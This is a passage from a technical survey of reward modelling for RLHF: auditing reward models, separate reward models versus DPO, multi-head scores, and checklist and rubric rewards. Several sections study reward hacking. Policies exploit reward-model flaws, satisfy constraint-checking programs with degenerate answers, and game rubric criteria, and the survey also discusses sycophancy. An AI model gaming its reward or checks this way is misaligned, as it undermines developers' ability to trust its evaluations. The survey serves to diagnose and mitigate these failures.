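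Best-of-N sampling takes less compute than a short RL run, but results from Malik and colleagues suggest that it is a weaker check. Some of their reward models chose well among 16 answers and still trained poor policies. A short RL run is closer to how the reward model will be used in training, although the over-optimisation experiments in the previous section show that some flaws appear only after hundreds of steps.

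That is a reason to repeat the audit as training continues, using new answers from the current policy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They train a detector on the answers of a policy that searches for the reward model's weaknesses, then use the detector to reduce suspicious rewards during RLHF.

Choosing what to track remains difficult. Lamparth and colleagues found that, when people described a conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault, model replies that took their side were about 125 characters shorter than other replies. Penalising length might therefore unintentionally encourage sycophancy, though it did not in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. Measuring both length and sycophancy would catch this, but a bias that nobody measures can still grow. This kind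 of audit also gives up part of the original advantage, because developers must generate answers from a policy, and often train one briefly, before they can finish.

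## Should the reward model be trained separately from the policy?

In most cases, the reward model should be trained separately from the policy. Developers can test a separate reward model before any policy learns from it, and policies that use one to learn from fresh answers usually do better than policies trained directly on the same preference data. In theory, this extra step should not improve the policy, and researchers disagree about why it does. Separate training doesn't make the reward model independent of the policy, because developers often start both from the same model.

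### The original argument

The case for separation goes back to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018), which proposed that one model should learn what the user wants and another should learn how to achieve it. The paper assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For example, known methods can take exponentially long to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but checking a proposed route is quick.

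Training the reward model separately lets developers inspect the objective apart from the policy's behaviour. Leike and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true scores in nine Atari games and found that they matched well in some, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. If an agent plays Breakout badly, a developer can see that the reward model is at least partly at fault, correct it with more feedback, and later use it to train a more capable agent. Users also don't have to judge everything the agent does, since the reward model evaluates most of it.

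Reuse was the weakest of these advantages. In one Atari experiment, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward rose while its true score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues therefore wanted users to keep giving feedback and updating the reward model while the agent trained. They also warned that a correct reward model isn't enough to make a policy trustworthy, because the agent can still behave badly if, for example, it explored too little.

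### The objection from DPO

A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the preference data. Its scores can lose some of that information but can't add to it, however many new answers it scores. Swamy et al. point out that this follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data never increases the information it contains about its source.

DPO turns the objection into a working method. As described earlier, solving the formula for RLHF's optimal policy for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels in the difference between two answers' scores. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\phi$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that contains no separate reward model:

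$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In the Moon-landing example, where C's reward is 2 points above B's, RLHF at $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the ratio of C's probability to B's by about 55. DPO trains the policy toward the same multiplier, since 0.5 times the logarithm of 55 is about 2.

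Swamy et al. prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if training finds the exact optimum, the policy can represent that optimum, and both methods can express the same set of reward functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyses cases where the reward model, the policy or both are too limited, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy is adequate but the reward model isn't, DPO has the advantage. If both fall short, either method can do better. Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, fitted these predictions.

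### Why the detour helps anyway

Swamy et al. tested the equivalence on summaries of Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of models. They trained a policy with ordinary, offline DPO. They also trained a reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same SFT model and adding only one layer. In what they call online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Both methods used the DPO loss, so these experiments did not test PPO.

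Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, although the two should have tied according to the theorem. The gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. Online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. The researchers considered five explanations that they found insufficient.

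| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh answers are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned from the old data, so they carry no new human preferences |
| Offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model | The gap appeared even though both methods used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of training examples with new prompts barely changed the win rate |
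| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when all the preference data came from one SFT model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they also ranked familiar answers better, which still needs explaining |

The explanation that survived is the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Suppose people prefer explanations of under 100 words. A reward model only has to learn to count the words in a finished answer, but a policy must judge at word 60 whether its next sentence will leave room for the rest. In RLHF's optimal policy, the probability of each token is

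$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,x,y_{\le t}\right]$$

The expectation covers every way the reference model might finish the answer. DPO has to learn this whole quantity from human comparisons. RLHF learns only $r$ from them, then works out the rest by sampling answers from the policy, which takes computation but no more labels. If the reward model learns a simple rule, RLHF also needs to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches all policies.

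Shi and colleagues compare how many labeled comparisons a separate reward model and DPO need on an artificial task with two-token answers. If only $k$ of $d$ possible features affect people's preferences, the reward model's error after $n$ comparisons can shrink to about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 4,096 features, of which 5% matter, DPO would need roughly 2.4 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. The saving is useful but not dramatic, and 5% is within the range they quote for a real reward model.

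Swamy et al. then removed the generation–verification gap in two ways. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online DPO gained only about 1 point over offline DPO. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one, online DPO gained nothing. To apply that reward accurately, a judge must know the human summary, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Another pass of offline DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

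These tests support the explanation but don't prove it. Two-word summaries also leave little room for fresh answers to differ from old ones, so other explanations might predict the same result. All the experiments used summaries.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of the account. They trained Pythia-1B with the DPO loss to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles from other routes. The model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it never produced a valid cycle. DPO can therefore teach a model to recognize correct answers without teaching it to generate them. A model can score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ while raising their total probability by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, an answer that started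 with a probability of one in a trillion would reach only about one in 45 million.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute DPO models' less accurate rankings to their reliance on particular tokens. Raising the reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, DPO models usually ranked paraphrased and translated answers less accurately than ordinary reward models, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code. This undermines one reason Swamy et al. gave for the poorer rankings, but not the case for a further training step, since a model that can recognise a valid cycle but never write one still has to learn how.

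The advantage of a separate reward model should disappear when judging is as hard as producing, or when there is enough preference data to teach the policy directly. Leike and colleagues noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception to their assumption that judging is easier, unless the user also wants an explanation. The advantage also disappears if the reward model fails to learn a rule that is easy to check in principle. A program can easily check for a forbidden letter, but most of the leading reward models on RewardBench 2 failed more than half of the items that tested such constraints.

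### DPO against PPO, and old answers against fresh ones

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO-based RLHF by training Tülu 2 13B on five preference datasets with each method. PPO used a reward model trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. The table shows PPO's average advantage over DPO in points.

| Measure | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
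| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction-following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Average of all six | +0.7 |

PPO's advantage over DPO was small. On safety, it came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is part of the instruction-following measure. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

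A second comparison isolates the value of fresh answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on users' prompts and labelled the answers in every run with the same public reward model. The runs differed in how often the copy of the policy that wrote the answers was updated.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
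|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 |
| DPO on answers from the starting model only | 53.2 |
| DPO, policy copy updated every 10 steps | 81.6 |
| DPO, policy copy updated every step | 83.1 |
| GRPO, policy copy updated every step | 75.2 |

Fresh answers mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, but they didn't have to be perfectly fresh. In a similar experiment on mathematics with verifiable rewards, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step.

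This only appears to contradict the claim by Swamy et al. that fresh answers have no value in themselves. The public reward model was trained on preference data that the policy never saw, so its score for each new answer could give the policy more information from that data. People could not label new answers every ten steps, so this kind of training needs a reward model or another automatic judge.

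The benefit may shrink as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) reports that GRPO's lead over offline DPO fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. The models in that study were learning to judge code against checkable answers, so the trend may not hold for RLHF.

### Five designs compared

Developers can freeze a separate reward model, retrain it on new answers, have it share weights with a second output that generates text, give it the policy's internal activations as input, or use the policy to score its own answers. The choice affects how long an audit stays valid.

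| Design | What an auditor can test | When the audit goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Its score for any answer, before RL begins | The scores never change, but the audit covers less as the policy writes new kinds of answer |
| Reward model retrained on fresh answers | Each version, in the same way | At each retraining |
| Reward model that shares weights with a second output for writing text | Its score for any answer, once its own training ends | As for a frozen reward model |
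| Reward model that reads the policy's internal activity | Its score for an answer, given one version of the policy | After every training step |
| Policy that judges itself | Its verdicts at one point in training | After every training step, unless a frozen copy does the judging |

A frozen reward model is the easiest kind to audit. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* points out that an auditor can write any two answers and compare their scores, without the prompting needed to test a chatbot. The reward implied by a DPO policy is harder to use, because the auditor also needs the reference model. It can also rank answers poorly. In one test with four answers to each question, a DPO model's top choice matched GPT-4 Turbo's 22.9% of the time, less often than the 25% expected by chance.

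Making a frozen reward model larger improved the policy only modestly. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one, the improvement from best-of-N sampling rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but the average score of the policy trained with PPO rose by 0.6.

Unlike freezing, retraining can correct the reward model where the policy has begun to exploit it. But developers must repeat the audit for each version, both on a fixed set of answers to catch regressions and on the policy's latest answers. Benchmark scores may not show whether the retraining worked. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained reward models from the same 32-billion-parameter model on answers from different writers, and found that gains on fixed benchmarks did not always lead to better policies.

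Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tested several of these designs with the same RL algorithm, GRPO. Their own method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activity from which the policy computes its next token. After each step, R2M trains the reward model on a new preference pair, the answers it scored highest and lowest. This training updates only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states.

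| Reward model during GRPO | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| Frozen after extra training on preference data | 31.5 | 66.3 |
| Scoring layer retrained at every step | 32.0 | 67.0 |
| R2M | 35.6 | 81.0 |

The first column of scores gives length-controlled win rates and the second gives ordinary ones. Retraining only the scoring layer improved conversation but worsened summaries, so frequent updates do not always help. Neither this method nor R2M used new human labels while the policy trained, whereas Leike and colleagues had proposed that users correct the reward model. Wang and colleagues' random checks, described earlier, are closer to that proposal, and frequent checks improved the policy's answers.

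R2M's reward model also got better at predicting held-out human preferences. Its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. But it is the hardest of the separate reward models to audit, because the same answer can receive a different score after every training step as the policy's hidden states change. Training the reward model on its own rankings could also entrench a bias, even if its average accuracy rises. If it overrates flattery, for example, flattering answers will often rank highest, and the next update will favour them again.

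Even when a reward model shares weights with a policy, an audit of it need not go out of date so quickly. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained one network to produce both a score, using the usual reward-model loss, and next-token probabilities, using DPO. Across five datasets, its scores were on average 3.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than those of an ordinary reward model, depending on the starting model. They then used the reward model to train a separate policy with PPO, so an auditor could test the reward model like any frozen one. As training went on, GPT-4 increasingly preferred that policy's conversational responses to those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

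A policy that judges itself can be trained without a second model, but it must be a capable judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that training Qwen3-32B to judge answers raised its accuracy by 10%. The same training did almost nothing for Qwen3-1.7B, which also did not improve as a policy when it judged its own answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise judgements to train models' writing, which it describes as self-improvement, and found a similar trend. Win rates against the starting models rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

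Swamy et al. found that best-of-N sampling improved a DPO policy even when the policy's own implicit reward chose the answer, but that a separate reward model ranked the answers significantly better. Using the policy as its own judge also complicates audits, because an update meant to improve its answers can change how it judges them too. A developer can avoid this by using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge, which amounts to using a frozen reward model.

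### Separate training is not independence

Developers commonly start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint, as Swamy et al. and Ivison et al. did. Both models then begin with the same factual errors and gaps in knowledge. If the SFT model treats an invented law as real, a reward model built from it may not penalize the policy for citing that law.

HAF-RM shows that a reward model that shares weights with a policy can be biased towards that policy's answers. Liu and colleagues compared answers generated by such a network with answers of similar quality from a model trained only with DPO. The network's reward scores favoured its own answers.

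Building the reward model from a different model family than the policy changes which faults the policy learns, though not necessarily how many. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a Qwen policy's unearned share was about the same with a Llama reward model as with a Qwen one, but with the Llama model the policy invented details far less often and left more factual questions unanswered. However, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from a different starting model than the policy sometimes trained it poorly.

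A developer could get some of the benefit without that drawback by training with a related reward model and using an unrelated one to check the policy's answers. Answers on which the two disagree are good candidates for human review. However, if both were trained on the same labels, they may share a fault that came from the labellers, such as a preference for longer answers. The second reward model therefore needs labels from other people as well as a different starting model.

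## Should preferences be split into separate parts?

Splitting preferences helps most with requirements that people can state and check separately, such as a word limit or a minimum level of safety. But a model can meet every such requirement and still write a bad answer, so several successful systems also use an overall judgement of the answer.

### Weights and thresholds

A single score doesn't show how a reward model weighed helpfulness against risk. If the model gave several named scores instead, developers could test the safety score by itself, replace it without retraining the rest, or give it more weight. They would still have to decide how to combine the scores.

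Suppose answer P scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while answer Q scores 0.6 and 0.9. The table adds a compromise, answer R, and compares three ways of choosing among the answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with equal weights | Helpfulness, if safety is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | ruled out |
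| Q | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

P scores highest with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and Q scores highest with equal weights. P overtakes Q when the weight on helpfulness rises above 0.625. R doesn't score highest under any weights, because an even mixture of P and Q averages 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.65 for safety, both higher than R's scores.

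A minimum safety score of 0.5 rules out P, however helpful it is, so Q wins if it is the only other answer. If R is also available, R beats Q because safety above the minimum doesn't count. A threshold also treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as completely different. Developers need another rule for prompts where every answer scores below the minimum.

These choices also affect the trained policy. If the reference model gives P and Q equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives P 80% of the time under the first pair of weights and 27% under equal weights. If P instead gets a reward of zero for missing the minimum, and Q's reward is its helpfulness score of 0.6, the policy gives P about once in 400 answers.

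Choosing the weights is a judgement about values. Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety mean that a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.4 in safety. Whether that is acceptable depends on who will use the answer and who could be harmed. Setting the minimum is the same kind of judgement, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would let P back in. If developers fit the weights to preference data, the labellers make the judgement instead.

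Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is a well-known early example of splitting preferences. Its training used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score when a prompt was risky or an answer scored low on safety.

### ArmoRM's 19 heads

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) split the score much further. They froze an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3 8B and added 19 labelled heads, small output layers that each predict one kind of rating, such as correctness, honesty or the readability of code. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* has a similar design with five heads.

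The heads learn from ratings, which carry more information than preference pairs. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. But ratings take more work to collect. Zhang and colleagues point out that labellers must score each answer on several dimensions, which gives them more to disagree about. ArmoRM's training data came from eight existing public datasets. Each covered only some of the 19 ratings, and the missing ones were ignored during training.

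A separate network reads the prompt $x$ and gives each head a weight $g_i(x)$. The final score is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is the score from head $i$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most heads favoured wordy answers, so the developers chose each $\lambda_i$ to remove that head's correlation with verbosity on one dataset. As the work on bias substitution showed, this kind of correction can leave a bias in place for answers to the same prompt.

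ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting preferences, because ArmoRM's heads and weighting network were trained on extra data. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a single-score model trained on the same data.

ArmoRM's developers let the weights vary with the prompt because they considered fixed ones too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, but much less in a mathematics problem. However, varying the weights makes them hard to explain. In one example from the model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", yet the head for code complexity has the largest weight.

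### Do the heads match their labels?

An informal audit published online tested each of ArmoRM's heads separately. It first used 800 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, in which labellers had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful answer. It then used pairs from HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's set of human ratings on a 0–4 scale, in which the answers differed by at least 2 points on one target rating and by at most 1 on each of the other four. The table shows how often each head gave the higher score to the preferred answer in HH-RLHF, or to the answer with the higher target rating in HelpSteer2.

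| Head | HH-RLHF | Pairs that differ mainly in the labelled quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 95% |

The HH-RLHF results don't prove that the labels are wrong. If people preferred shorter answers, even a perfect verbosity head would score below 50%. The HelpSteer2 pairs are a better test, and the verbosity head clearly passed. The complexity head also did well, though on only 35 pairs. The helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads were right only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing, even though ArmoRM had trained on an earlier dataset with the same five kinds of rating.

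The audit's results for the other 14 heads are unreliable. It labeled some of them "engagement" and "depth", names that are not in the list Wang and colleagues published, so its results for a "safety" head may describe a different head.

The helpfulness and correctness heads also overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between their scores across 1,600 answers. Some overlap is reasonable, because a wrong answer is usually unhelpful. But with this much overlap, moving weight from helpfulness to correctness would rarely change which answer scores highest, even if a developer thought it made the reward stricter about facts.

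### Scores from set questions

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used a general language model in place of trained heads. It rated each answer on 13 features, such as whether the answer was factual, easy to read or too long. The researchers then fitted a weight $\lambda_c$ for each feature $c$ to preference data:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(x,y_1)-r_c(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

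This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the single score. When GPT-3.5 supplied the ratings, "enough detail" had a weight of 0.235. An answer one standard deviation more detailed than an otherwise equal one would therefore win about 56% of the time.

Go and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on the same data. Each model picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random answer from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's pick won 74% of the time and the ordinary model's won 59%. On SHP, a preference dataset built from Reddit posts and comments, they won 58% and 56% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

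The compositional model also over-optimised less and needed little data. Two copies trained on separate sets of more than about 500 comparisons gave similar scores, whereas the scores of ordinary reward models still differed. This makes sense because training only had to fit 14 weights, one for each feature and one for length.

The names of the features can still mislead. In one fitted model, the largest weight was a positive one on "fail to consider context". In the published examples, good answers tend to score high on this feature, so the scale probably runs from ignoring the context to using it. An auditor who relied on the name would conclude that the model rewarded ignoring the context.

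### Does editing one part change only what was intended?

There is very little evidence on whether editing one part of a reward changes only the intended behaviour of a policy. Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, and Go and colleagues used best-of-N sampling. Zhang and colleagues did change the weight of a safety feature, but measured only the reward scores. In the closest test, Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to a reward model. The penalty shortened a policy's answers as intended but also made them less accurate.

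Better evidence would come from training several policies that differ only in the weight given to one part, then measuring all the other parts. ArmoRM's heads overlap, so a policy that learns to raise one head's score will probably raise the scores of related heads too.

### Checklists and rubrics as rewards

Labelled heads and set questions use the same criteria for every prompt. A checklist or rubric can list what a particular prompt requires. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes checklists for 130,000 prompts from real users. For each prompt, smaller models wrote answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5 72B then wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. The same model scored new answers on every item, with help from a program on items that code could check. In each pair of answers used for DPO, the preferred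 answer was the one with the higher weighted average.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write the rubrics. In their system, Rubric-ARM, one 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric for the prompt and another uses it to choose between two answers. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, alternating between the two, and gave a reward when the choice matched the preference label.

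The table compares policies that started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. All were trained with DPO, so none of these results concern RLHF in the strict sense.

| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a single score | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
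| ArmoRM, 19 heads | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | – | 83.7 | 57.8 | 42.5 |

The first three tests measure whether answers meet stated requirements. The last two columns are win rates, length-controlled for AlpacaEval.

Comparing the two rows for the 72B judge is the fairest test of splitting, because the same model judged answers to the same prompts in both. The checklist improved all five results. Part of the improvement came from the programs, but the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them.

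ArmoRM's 19 heads had no clear advantage over Skywork's single score. ArmoRM did better on two tests and worse on two, though it was the smaller model. Rubric-ARM had the highest score on three of the four tests where it was evaluated. However, Xu and colleagues copied most of the other figures from earlier papers, so small differences may come from how the tests were set up.

In these experiments, scoring the answers with checklists took about four days on eight GPUs, compared with three hours for training the policy. Using fewer scores per checklist item cut the scoring time by more than half, with some loss of accuracy. Checklist scoring also identified the better answer in only 71% of RewardBench's safety items, compared with 93% for Skywork. A checklist drawn from a harmful request may just list what the user asked for.

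People can also write the criteria. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with rubrics raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the paper's own benchmark by 6.7 points. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on part of the same benchmark, which has 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The average training score peaked in the third of five passes and then fell.

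Results on strict constraints are less consistent. *QUBRIC* (2026), which combines rubrics with rewritten prompts, raised an Arena-Hard score from 71.0 to 76.5 but lowered the IFEval score by 1.7 points. Training with rubrics on the original prompts gave an Arena-Hard score of only 68.6, so the rubrics alone do not explain the gain.

### Criteria nobody listed

When a reward leaves out a quality, training gives the policy no reason to preserve it. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and suit its context.

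Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the same problem with rewards computed only by programs. Across five model set-ups, this training raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9, but the quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Frontier models can fail in the same way. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.0 for quality. Without that constraint, its answer scored 9.3.

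Yoon and colleagues first tried to fix this by also rewarding answers that the original model considered likely, given the request without its constraints. Policies exploited that reward too, by repeating phrases, because repetition is easy to predict. The researchers then set a range for each prompt, based on two answers from the original model:

- The lower limit was the likelihood of its answer to the full prompt. Below it, the policy received only the programs' reward.
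- The upper limit was the likelihood of its answer to the request without the constraints. Above it, the policy received nothing.
- Between the limits, an answer that met at least one constraint earned a small bonus.

This kept quality at 4.6 and raised the IFBench score to 34.6, which is less than half the gain from the programs alone.

Rubrics that cover more than constraints have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model. Frontier models preferred the trained policy when they judged with the rubric, but models of the same class preferred the starting model when they judged without it. The policy had learned to satisfy the listed criteria, but its responses had become less precise, relevant and concise. Checking each criterion more strictly reduced the problem but did not remove it.

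Adding up a rubric's criteria can create another loophole. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Suppose a correct diagnosis has a weight of 5 and five presentation criteria have a weight of 1 each. An answer with the wrong diagnosis and perfect presentation then scores 0.5, the same as an answer with the right diagnosis that fails every presentation criterion. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the answer meets every criterion in a group, which works like the safety threshold in the first example.

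Other remedies make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step. To detect gaming, it compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Neither can guarantee that the list of criteria is complete.

Using the same rubrics for training and testing would hide gaps in the rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) presents this double use as an advantage, since expert rubrics are expensive and can serve both purposes. But a policy's score on rubrics like those it was trained on is weak evidence of how it does on qualities the experts left out, so developers also need a test that doesn't use a rubric.

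### The case for a single score

A person who compares two whole answers can consider things that a list would omit and judge how qualities interact. For example, extra detail improves a correct explanation of a medicine's dosage, but it can make a wrong one more convincing and therefore more dangerous. A sum of separate scores with fixed weights gives the same bonus for detail in both cases. A single-score reward model can learn the difference from comparisons, without anyone writing a rule for it.

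Comparisons are also easier to collect than ratings on many dimensions, and Skywork's single score produced better AlpacaEval results than the checklists did. However, a reward model that could learn such interactions might still learn something else, such as a preference for length. *QUBRIC* also tried RLHF with a newer Skywork reward model, and the answers grew so long that training became unstable, even with a length penalty.

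An overall judgement and separate checks can cover for each other, which is why Pyatkin and colleagues and the developers of Beam combined them.
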